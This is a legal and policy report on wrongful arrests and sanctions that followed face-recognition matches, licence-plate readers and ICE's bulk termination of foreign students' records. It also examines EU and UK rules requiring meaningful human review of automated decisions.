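Detroit paid Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The city also agreed to new rules, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

Detroit police may now run a face recognition search only when investigating certain violent crimes or a serious home invasion. They can't request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup, and they need other reliable evidence before holding the lineup. The officer running a lineup must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the face match. Investigators must disclose the probe image, any edits to it and anything that makes the result less reliable. Breaching the policy is major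 misconduct, and the penalty is dismissal.

A second examiner and a supervisor must also approve each lead. The police department called its checks "three independent sign offs" in a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The checks are not fully independent, because all three people look at a pair of faces that the software selected for being similar. The requirement for other evidence protects suspects better, since a suspect's phone records or DNA do not depend on his appearance. In Williams's case, the police could not have used the contractor's identification to get a warrant.

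The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023, and notice to prosecutors in cases that lacked other evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not weaken the new protections before then.

### Robert Dillon and the lineup in Florida

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, sued three Florida police agencies and two officers in June 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) and the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026) describe his lawyers' allegations.

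Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photographs through a face search system run by a third agency, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. The system returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant employee then picked his photograph out of a lineup. On that evidence, the Jacksonville Beach police obtained a warrant, and Dillon was arrested in August 2024.

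The employee who ran the search could have rejected the photographs as too grainy, but the investigators had better reasons to stop. A McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a regular, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and told the police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. The police had also searched licence-plate camera records and found no sign of his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime. This proved little by itself, since he could have borrowed a car, but it supported his account. According to the lawsuit, the police kept all of this from the court, so whoever issued the warrant had less reason to refuse it. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. A prosecutor later dropped the charges.

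The lineup was weaker confirmation than it may have looked, because a face search finds people who resemble the suspect. When the police place the closest match among photographs chosen in the ordinary way, an honest witness is likely to choose the lookalike. A search of a larger database may find a closer resemblance, which can make a mistaken witness more confident.

### Jason Killinger and the casino's "100 percent match"

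Casinos use face recognition to compare each visitor with a watchlist of people they have banned, and the software alerts security when it finds a match. If a casino checks 5,000 visitors a day against a list of 2,000 people, the software makes ten million comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, it would raise about ten false alerts a day.

Jason Killinger, a delivery driver, was playing at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 when its system identified him as a man banned for sleeping there. *Complaint* (2025), by his lawyer, Keyser-Cooper, includes quotations from a police body camera. It alleges that a security guard looked at Killinger's driving licence, apologised and left him alone, but that other guards handcuffed him moments later.

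The police officer who came, Richard Jager, had both men's licences to compare. The banned man was five years older, had a different eye colour and was 50 pounds lighter. A records check showed that both licences were valid, which should have suggested that they belonged to two people. Jager instead suspected that a contact at the licensing department had supplied Killinger with two identities. He told his supervisor that he doubted Killinger's story partly because the casino's "software is pretty cool". The supervisor could have told Jager to look at Killinger's other documents, but agreed to an arrest so that the jail could check Killinger's fingerprints.

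According to the *Complaint*, Jager said he would have only cited Killinger for trespassing if Killinger had admitted to being the other man. The fingerprints confirmed that Killinger had told the truth about his identity, but the trespass case continued under his own name.

Because Jager arrested Killinger on the spot, no prosecutor or magistrate had to approve the arrest first. A lawyer in the city prosecutor's office later could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and asked a detective to investigate. The detective watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that her superiors ordered her not to write a report saying the arrest was wrongful, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update.

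Jager testified that police customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He has since had training and says he would not make the same decision again. He also said that Killinger's height differed by a couple of inches from that on his licence, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*.

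Killinger's evidence about custom matters because, to hold an American city liable for an officer's violation of someone's rights, the claimant must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused it. In March 2026 the judge, Miranda Du, allowed him to add Reno as a defendant over its training of officers. The casino has settled with him. His lawyers have asked Du to find the city liable without a jury trial.

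The two sides also disagree about how often the casino's system is wrong. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of alerts were false. A former guard put it at closer to half and said he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%. The guard apparently has no way of knowing the rate for every shift, but even the director's estimate means that a match needs checking before anyone handcuffs a customer. Killinger's lawyers say the casino's records show that its staff bring criminal charges against nearly 1,000 people a year without police oversight. That figure does not show how many of those people the software had misidentified.

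### Why nobody knows how many people police have wrongly arrested

When Dillon sued in June 2026, the ACLU counted 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States because of a false face match. Earlier that year Yu and Wessler, two of its lawyers, published a list of 14, beginning with Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in 2019. In at least seven of the 14 cases, a lineup followed the face search. The ACLU brings some of these lawsuits and so has an interest in the question, but others can check the cases because its list names the people.

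The true number must be at least that high and could be much higher, because people cannot complain about a search they never hear of. Maryland police obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, over bank fraud in three counties. A bank investigator had emailed the thief's picture to a list, and someone on the list ran a face search. The investigator told one police department that the match came from facial recognition, but told the other two only that someone had "recognized" her. According to the ACLU, the police did not disclose the search when they asked for a warrant. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

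Other cases disappear from the records. When an innocent person pleads guilty to get out of jail, the arrest counts as a success, and the authorities have erased the record of Dillon's arrest. There is also no national count of face searches, so the 15 cases can't be used to calculate an error rate. Most of the known victims are Black. Tests have found higher false-match rates for Black people, which may partly explain this, but so may differences in whom the police search for and whose photographs they hold.

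### The case for using matches as leads

Police departments defend face searches as a way to find suspects they would otherwise miss. In 2026, Sparks, a city next to Reno, accepted a federal grant for face recognition software, aiming to reduce retail theft calls by at least 10% within months. Its police chief, Chris Crawforth, told the city council that a match would be "supporting evidence and not standalone proof", according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. Only five employees were to have access.

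Treating a face match as a lead is reasonable. Police also act on anonymous tips, which can be wrong or malicious, and nobody expects a tip to prove guilt. The match might have done Williams little harm if a detective had used it only as a reason to ask where he had been. When no witness will come forward, a match may be the only lead.

But the argument depends on what police do after the search. Crawforth's department promised to attach a disclaimer to each result, in line with a federal policy template under which a match is advisory and does not justify an arrest without further investigation. The report that led to Williams's arrest carried nearly the same warning. The disclaimers call for more investigation but don't specify what evidence is needed. Detroit's new policy does, and Indiana has a similar rule in state law.

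### Armed stops after licence-plate errors

A misread licence plate can lead to an armed police stop within minutes. In 2009 a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's licence plate and flagged the plate as stolen. The stolen plate belonged to a grey truck, and Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The officers with the camera could have compared the vehicles before radioing a colleague, and he could have read her plate before stopping her, but they did not. Several officers pointed guns at Green and handcuffed her. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unlawful, and the city later settled.

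A license plate reader can produce a false match even when it reads the plate correctly. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam at gunpoint and made her and four girls, the youngest aged six, lie on the ground. Her car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million.

Comparing the vehicle with the one in the register, as some Dutch parking reviewers do, would have prevented both stops. But an officer following a car that may be stolen has little time and expects the driver to be dangerous, so the comparison needs to happen before the alert goes out.

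### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets US immigration agents photograph someone on the street and search government records for the person's name and immigration status. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection both use it. The technology news site 404 Media revealed its existence in June 2025.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that, according to ICE officials, an apparent match is "definitive" about a person's status, and an agent may disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. This is an opposition politician's account of what officials said, not a published rule. If agents followed it, a citizen whom the app had mistaken for someone else could not correct the error on the spot. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, has said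 that the app is lawful, uses a deliberately high threshold for matches and searches only limited immigration records.

A high threshold did not prevent a mistake in Oregon. In a court case over an immigration arrest there, an agent testified that he had scanned a woman who was already in handcuffs. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that he photographed her twice and the app returned two different names, both wrong. According to WIRED's account of the testimony, the agent considered the first match only a maybe, and he and his colleagues called out the name to see whether she would respond. He also said that the app did not show a confidence level for its matches. His caution is hard to reconcile with a rule that matches are definitive, but he still cited a possible face match among the grounds for the arrest.

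In Detroit a detective, a supervisor, a prosecutor and a magistrate all had to approve Williams's arrest. An immigration agent on the street can scan and detain someone without any of these approvals, so the main safeguard is the agent's doubt about the match.

Federal rules once gave more protection. A 2023 Homeland Security directive prohibited agencies from using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement action and required a person to review possible matches first. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the department had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition as it cleared the way for the app. A 2024 White House memo also required human oversight of AI that affects people's rights. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025, but the new memo still requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, along with testing and an assessment of its likely effects.

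The new memo gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. Homeland Security's public list of its AI systems, released in January, showed that ICE had not finished assessing Mobile Fortify, though agents had used the app since the previous spring. The memo is a White House instruction to federal agencies, so the Oregon woman could not simply sue ICE for ignoring it. She would have to rely on older constitutional limits on searches and arrests, as Williams, Dillon and Killinger did.

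## The mass termination of foreign students' records in the United States in 2025

In early 2025, ICE, the immigration agency whose agents use Mobile Fortify, compared a list of foreign students with a crime database and then terminated the official records of about 5,500 of them. A computer found the matches, and officials handled the list at every later stage. When students sued, Judge Ana Reyes questioned one of those officials, Andre Watson, about how the agency had chosen the students. His answers, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), are the fullest public account of the operation.

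### How 1.3 million names became 6,400

Watson, an assistant director at ICE, testified that leaders of its parent department, Homeland Security, had told ICE to check the country's foreign students against the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a federal database of police records. His staff named the effort the Student Criminal Alien Initiative, but nobody had set it out in writing.

Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names through the database in batches, which Watson estimated took two to three weeks. The search produced more than 16,000 hits, which the staff cut to 13,900 and then to just over 6,400. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, attributes the whole reduction to false matches. If that is right, about 60% of the computer's hits were for the wrong person. Watson was less definite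 and described the identity check as one part of the analysis.

This was ordinary database matching, in which a program compares the identifying details in two lists and reports where they agree. Watson mentioned no face recognition, risk score or learned model, and the task did not need one. Such programs have existed for decades, and their main weakness has always been that they can confuse different people whose details match, which Reyes illustrated with two men called John Smith.

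Even when a match was correct, it gave officials little information about the student. NCIC includes people who were arrested but never convicted, people ticketed for reckless driving but never charged, and missing persons. Watson agreed with Reyes that an entry does not mean that someone has committed a crime. The immigration rule on criminal activity is much narrower. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 2026 *Memorandum Opinion*, in a case brought by Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, that a student breaks the rule by being convicted of a violent crime that can carry more than a year in prison. To apply that rule, someone had to read what each student had been accused of and how the case had ended.

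### What a terminated record meant

A visa lets a foreign student travel to the United States. Permission to stay is called status, and it can continue after the visa expires. Universities report each student's enrolment and progress to SEVIS, a database that ICE runs and uses to look for students who have broken the terms of their stay.

Before 2025, ICE rarely terminated SEVIS records on its own initiative. A government witness in Bushireddy's case said it had done so about six times in 2024, and estimated 5,500 for January to early May 2025. The witness said such terminations had historically been for emergencies, such as a school reporting that a student was threatening to kill a teacher.

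ICE entered the reason as "otherwise failing to maintain status" and noted that the student had appeared in a criminal records check "and/or" had lost their visa. On its website, Homeland Security told students whose records had been terminated for violating their status to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. These students also lost their permission to work, and ICE might investigate whether they had left. Bradley Banias, a lawyer for about 125 of the students, told Reyes that none of them had received advance notice from the government.

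The government argued in court that a termination was only a red flag that prompted the university to check whether a student was still following the rules. At the hearing before Reyes, its lawyer, Johnny Walker, said that the student suing, Akshar Patel, had been lawfully in the country all along. He conceded that "failure to maintain status" was not the right description. He guessed that somebody had picked it from a drop-down menu because it came with a box for typing in the database hit. He did not know who, and said it could have been a contractor or a junior employee.

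Reyes pointed out that ICE could have written to alert the universities, some of which had barred students from classes after seeing the terminations. Sooknanan later rejected the government's argument, partly because the State Department's own manual calls SEVIS the definitive record of student status.

### Akshar Patel and the list of 735 names

Patel, an Indian national studying information systems at the University of Wisconsin, was about to graduate. He was in the country lawfully when police in Texas arrested him for reckless driving in November 2018. The charge was dismissed the following February, according to the *Order* protecting his record from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Reyes said the offence amounted to speeding. Patel told the court that he had disclosed it to federal agencies at least twice, and they had let him stay.

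Patel's lawsuit revealed the emails that led to the termination of his record. At 4:58 p.m. on 1 April 2025, Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students, including Patel, for review and "any action deemed appropriate". At 3:35 p.m. the next day, an official there replied that the department had checked the names against its own systems. The official asked how Homeland Security wanted State to prioritise revoking the visas of students who still had valid ones, and asked Homeland Security to terminate the SEVIS records of those who did not. Fifteen minutes later, a division chief at Homeland Security gave the instruction to terminate the records of everyone on the list.

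That went further than the State Department's emailed termination request, which covered only the students without a valid visa. Patel was among those students only because he had entered on a tourist visa, which expired after he lawfully changed to student status.

In a passage quoted by the magazine Reason, Judge Jeffrey White, who heard similar cases in California, wrote that the State Department had taken about 15 minutes to decide on the terminations. The email times in Patel's case suggest that it was Homeland Security that took about 15 minutes. State had the list for almost 23 hours, although it mentioned only a visa check in its reply.

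Over about three weeks, the State Department returned all of the roughly 6,400 names that ICE had sent. It had revoked more than 3,000 valid visas, and the other students' visas had already expired.

### The claim of case-by-case review

Reyes suggested to Watson that ICE should not terminate students' records merely because the students appeared in NCIC. Watson called that fair but said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome before sending spreadsheets to the State Department.

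They may well have had time to do that. Ten people working eight hours a day for two weeks could have spent about three minutes on each of 16,000 hits, and 20 people working for three weeks could have spent about nine. Running the searches would have taken some of that time, but reading a line that says how a case ended takes seconds.

The stronger reason for doubt is that the review left students on the list without evidence that they had been convicted. Patel's entry listed his case as dismissed, and Bushireddy's listed a misdemeanour shoplifting charge marked "DISMISSED". A third student, Manoj Mashatti, had been arrested for drunk driving, and ICE acknowledged that it had not known the outcome when it matched him to the record, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026). A reviewer applying the rule on criminal convictions would have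 removed Patel and Bushireddy from the list and checked the outcome of Mashatti's case.

When Reyes asked whether anyone had considered if Patel himself should be in the United States, Watson answered that his staff had scrutinised each record "based on the criminal history". Staff can sort thousands of histories carefully without deciding whether any of them justifies a penalty. The American Institute of Physics considers it unclear whether the review spared anyone. ICE referred about 900 more names than the estimated 5,500 records it terminated. The review may have spared some of those students, but others may have had no active record left to terminate, and both numbers are approximate.

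ICE later rechecked the students' identities and found 23 false matches, well under 1% of the names it had referred. By then, its staff had evidently become good at distinguishing people with the same name. This accuracy did not help Patel, whom they had correctly matched to a dismissed charge.

### Approval in bulk

The division chief could have refused to terminate the 735 records, so in that sense a human made the decision. But 15 minutes for 735 records is about 1.2 seconds each, half the time a Dutch parking officer has when reviewing two dozen images a minute. The parking officer also sees one car at a time and can drop a single fine, whereas the chief received a question about two groups, sorted by whether a visa was valid, which was unrelated to anything the students had done. To spare Patel, the chief would have had to find his entry among the others and write a separate instruction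 for him.

Sending names in bulk also let each department leave the judgement to the other. ICE passed the list to the State Department for review, and State checked its visa records and asked Homeland Security what it wanted done. Watson testified that he did not know how State had analysed the names and had not seen its reasons for revoking visas. Officials in each department could have believed that the other had reviewed the students individually.

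An official can reasonably approve a whole list of cases if the law attaches a consequence to a single fact and reliable records establish that fact for everyone on the list, provided the official checks the rule and the records first. ICE later restored all the students' records in bulk too, and examining each student first would only have prolonged the harm. The terminations were different because no law made an NCIC entry a ground for ending a student's record. Officials therefore needed to judge each case individually, which they could not do by signing a list.

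Advance notice would have helped to fill that gap. Reyes observed that if ICE had written to Patel first, he or his lawyers would have replied that he was lawfully in the country, and the case would have been unnecessary. A letter costs much less than a lawsuit, though ICE would still have needed a lawful reason to terminate the records of students who did not reply.

### Restored records and the court rulings

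By the hearing on 29 April, students had filed about 60 cases, and judges across the country were ordering ICE to reinstate records. On 25 April the government announced in court that ICE would reactivate the records of the students who had sued and of others in the same position, as the Immigration Policy Tracking Project documents. The restoration was retroactive, but SEVIS still shows that the termination took place.

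According to Sooknanan, the State Department apparently did not restore the students' visas it had revoked. Those students could remain in the country, but if they left, for example to visit a sick relative at home, they would need a new visa to return.

ICE issued a new policy on 26 April. It allows staff to terminate a record when they have objective evidence that a student has broken the terms of their status, or once they have confirmed that the State Department has revoked the student's visa. Judge Richard Leon, who decided Mashatti's case, noted that the policy does not specify whether an arrest can lead to termination. Under the visa provision, ICE could also send the State Department a list of database hits again, wait for it to revoke the visas, and then terminate the records.

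The government asked judges to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that there was nothing left to decide because the records had been restored. Leon found that nearly all the courts that considered this argument had rejected it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Patel v. Lyons*, Reyes ruled for Patel on 27 February 2026, and Patel's claim for legal fees was still open in June. Sooknanan ruled for Bushireddy in March and barred ICE from terminating her record for any reason not found in statute or regulation. Leon ruled for Mashatti in July and wrote that the government "should be ashamed of itself". Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026) reports that a federal court in South Dakota reached the same result in June in a case involving a dismissed drink-driving charge.

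Sooknanan and Leon found the terminations "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use to set aside agency actions that lack a reasoned basis. They did not have to decide how much of the work a computer had done, a question that arises directly under European law. This approach helps the person affected, because an agency cannot defend an unexplained decision by showing that an employee approved it.

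Other cases ended by agreement, including one in West Virginia, where a student and the government settled in July 2025 and each paid their own costs (ACLU of West Virginia, *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal*, 2025). A larger challenge by an association of universities is continuing in Boston. Judge Patti Saris rejected the government's argument that courts could not review its actions in that case in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). The case matters for students whose visas the State Department has not restored, because Sooknanan had said that no court could review the revocations.

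The statute on which Patel, Bushireddy and Mashatti won allowed the judges to set aside the terminations, but not to award students damages for lost work or for the weeks they spent fearing arrest. ICE also restored the records of students who had never sued. But students who had followed the website's instruction to leave, and whose visas the State Department had revoked, needed more than an active record to return.

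## The European rule against decisions made only by machine

American judges set aside the student terminations without having to decide how much of the work a computer had done. In the European Union that question comes first, because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. An authority can avoid the restriction by showing that a person took a real part in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out what counts as a real part.

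### What Article 22 prohibits

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions that must all be met for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court reads the word broadly. A fine, a benefit debt and a terminated student record would all count as decisions and meet the condition about effects. A refused loan doesn't change anyone's legal position, but its effect can be significant enough to meet the condition. "Automated processing" covers a fixed rule as well as a learned model. It includes profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, for example to predict whether they are reliable. A fraud score is profiling,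 but looking up a number plate to see whether someone has paid usually isn't.

The difficult word is "solely". On a literal reading, an authority could escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every case.

Although the article is worded as a right, the court treats it as a prohibition, so an authority can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. The contract and consent exceptions rarely apply when a public body imposes a decision on someone, so the body needs a law. The court says that this law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, are restricted further.

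Michigan's automatic fraud findings would have met all three conditions, so the agency would have needed a statute that allowed software to make them and gave claimants those protections. Robodebt's first year is harder to classify because employees applied the averages by hand. Article 22 provides little protection when an official wrongs someone by using a bad formula.

### A separate rule for criminal enforcement

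The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, covers police and prosecutors when they handle personal data to investigate crimes, prosecute them or carry out sentences. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides appropriate safeguards. Consent is not an exception, which is sensible because people may not feel free to refuse police who can arrest them.

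The only safeguard Article 11 itself specifies is the right to human intervention. The directive also lacks the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision. A person the police detain after a face match can therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation under EU data protection law than a customer refused a phone contract. National criminal procedure may fill the gap, as disclosure rules should have done in the Horizon trials.

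Either law can apply to the same kind of camera. A Dutch parking fine is legally a tax assessment, so the GDPR governs it, but a speeding prosecution falls under the Law Enforcement Directive. A country's own classification of an offence does not settle every case, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law.

### When a score is the decision

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to the woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a person's probability of repaying by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked about her data, the agency disclosed her score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

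The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that the score could itself be a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the lending decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The dispute was over whether the score counted as a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, nobody disputed that the scores were automated or that refusing credit was the kind of decision Article 22 covers.

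That step depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice did not set a percentage at which a person's reliance becomes strong. Even a high rate of agreement would not prove strong reliance, because a careful official who checks every case independently will agree with a very accurate system nearly all the time, as will an official who checks nothing. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at how the officials work, or add test cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

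One reasonable objection to the ruling is that it makes a company's legal duties depend on how much its customers rely on its product, which the company may not know. But without the ruling, organisations could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. ICE and the State Department split the review of the foreign students in this way, whether or not they meant to avoid a rule.

The ruling means that an enforcement authority can't always rely on an official's signature to show that a person made the decision. If a fraud score nearly always leads the authority to stop a benefit, the score may be the decision, even though an official signs the letter.

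### The right to an explanation

Another credit case settled what the person can then ask for. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

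An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned that people can't exercise their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to see which of her data it used and how. It may be able to do this by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but a complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough.

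That could be more useful than the formula. For example, a customer might be told, "You would have been accepted if you had lived at your address for two years rather than five months." If she has lived there for six years, she will know that the five-month figure is wrong.

Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse to explain its decision simply by citing trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. This procedure avoids a version of the problem in the Horizon trials, where defendants needed the error logs to argue that they should be allowed to see them. But the right concerns the processing of one person's data, so it would not obviously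 have entitled a subpostmaster to a list of faults reported by other branches.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits case gives particular reason to ask how much human review protects people. Over more than a decade, the tax administration wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over these benefits, often treating them as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by risk, and employees examined the ones with high scores. For part of that time, one factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

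An error could ruin a family, because the administration often reclaimed the whole benefit. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a family received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid the last €300 of its own share, the administration could demand all €12,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021 after a damning parliamentary inquiry.

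A person looked at the files that the model selected, so a ban on *solely* automated decisions might not have stopped much of this. Officials applied the rule on full repayment, which did not come from the model, and judges upheld it even when the family had made only a small mistake. A better reviewer could have noticed that a missing receipt was not evidence of fraud and still have had to demand the €12,000.

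The model did influence which families faced that rule. If two groups make mistakes equally often and the authority checks one twice as often, it will find about twice as many mistakes in that group. Every demand may look correct in its own file, so someone has to compare the groups to see the discrimination.

### What makes human review meaningful

In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority told the same tax administration to examine how it selects people to check. The administration was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). For 40% of them, the selection criteria came from general experience, which the authority does not accept as an adequate justification. For nearly 15% more, nobody had recorded where the criteria came from.

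The authority says that automated risk selection without a specific law is acceptable only on five conditions. The agency must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, then check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway. Significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention. The selection must not automatically have other significant effects, and people must be able to know about the selection.

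The authority recommends using a random sample alongside the algorithm. This can reveal whether the tool selects too many people from a particular group. The agency should also be able to show that its tool finds more violations than random checks would. If 1,000 random tax returns contain 50 errors and 1,000 returns selected by the tool contain 55, the tool provides very little benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination.

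Under the authority's test, human intervention is meaningful when a person's assessment determines the consequences instead of the computer's. The letter draws on guidance the authority issued in July 2025 and lists several requirements for such an assessment. The employee must have all the relevant information, including anything the affected person could add, and be able to take individual circumstances into account. The employee must also be competent to decide, understand at least roughly how the tool selects cases, and be able and willing to go against the algorithm. Time pressure or a confusing system can undermine the review so much that the decision still counts as solely automated.

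The tax administration reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of its tools and none for nearly 15%. The authority told the administration to find out whether the intervention was meaningful, rather than accepting the first figure as proof of compliance.

Being selected for a check is not normally a significant effect in itself, because most people can tolerate a few questions about a tax return. But the authority warns that repeated selection can become significant, for example if a tool keeps selecting chronically ill people with low incomes who deduct high medical costs. The table summarises how the authority applies Article 22 to different situations in tax administration.

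| Situation | Meaningful human review | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax assessment after a proper manual check | Yes | Does not apply |
| Extra questions or a light routine check | Makes no difference, since the effect is minor | Does not apply |
| Assessment issued automatically, without profiling, as the taxpayer declared | No | Dutch law has an exception, but the safeguards must be sufficient |
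| Risk profile automatically stored or shared for other decisions | No | Prohibited where the effect is significant, with no Dutch exception |

The Dutch exception in the third row lets public bodies make automated decisions that don't involve profiling. It is incomplete because it leaves those bodies to devise the safeguards, which under the GDPR should be in the law itself. The authority therefore wants an agency to check, for each process, whether ordinary administrative law, with its objections and appeals, protects people well enough. If it doesn't, parliament has to legislate.

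### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises Article 26 as requiring the organisation using the system to assign competent, trained people with enough authority to oversee it.

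The Act's list of high-risk uses includes face identification at a distance, some tools for police and immigration authorities, and systems that help decide who gets public benefits. But the Act concerns AI and is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or Horizon's bookkeeping, even though those two systems were among the most harmful described so far.

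Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that an inspector enforcing Article 14 can check that an organisation appointed an overseer and provided training, but will find it much harder to tell whether that person would override the system. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an organisation at least cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who cannot overturn its output.

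For remote biometric identification, which covers most searches for an unknown face, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A European casino with a watchlist like the one in Reno, if it could lawfully run such a system, would need two people to confirm the match before its guards detained anyone. Like Detroit's three sign-offs, these checks would not be fully independent of the software.

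Two-person verification is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers the authorities whose mistakes are most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. It also applies outside emergencies in which some flexibility is easy to defend, such as a search for someone who may be about to commit a violent crime.

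Article 26(10) requires police to get approval when they run a face search on recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person. The approval must come beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. Police do not need approval for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams was of this kind, because they had footage of the theft but no name.

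The same provision forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, which would rule out an arrest on a match alone. But in Williams's case, a security contractor had also picked him from six photographs, so the detective could have argued that the arrest did not rest *solely* on the software. Detroit's settlement is stricter, because under it even a match and a lineup together are not enough for a warrant.

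Under Article 86, people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a benefit claimant could use it even if a caseworker had carefully reviewed the score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

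Most of these rules do not apply yet. The duties for the listed high-risk uses, including Article 14 with its two-person check and the duties on users in Article 26, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, Bauer reports. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it is less clear whether the postponement covers it, but a right that depends on the high-risk category is hard to use before the rules for that category apply. Until then, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive and national law remain the main limits on a police decision that follows a face match.

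### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22 in its own version with Articles 22A to 22D, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. The new articles, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, are clearer than EU law about what makes a decision solely automated. They expressly define such a decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and they make the extent of profiling relevant to whether human involvement is meaningful.

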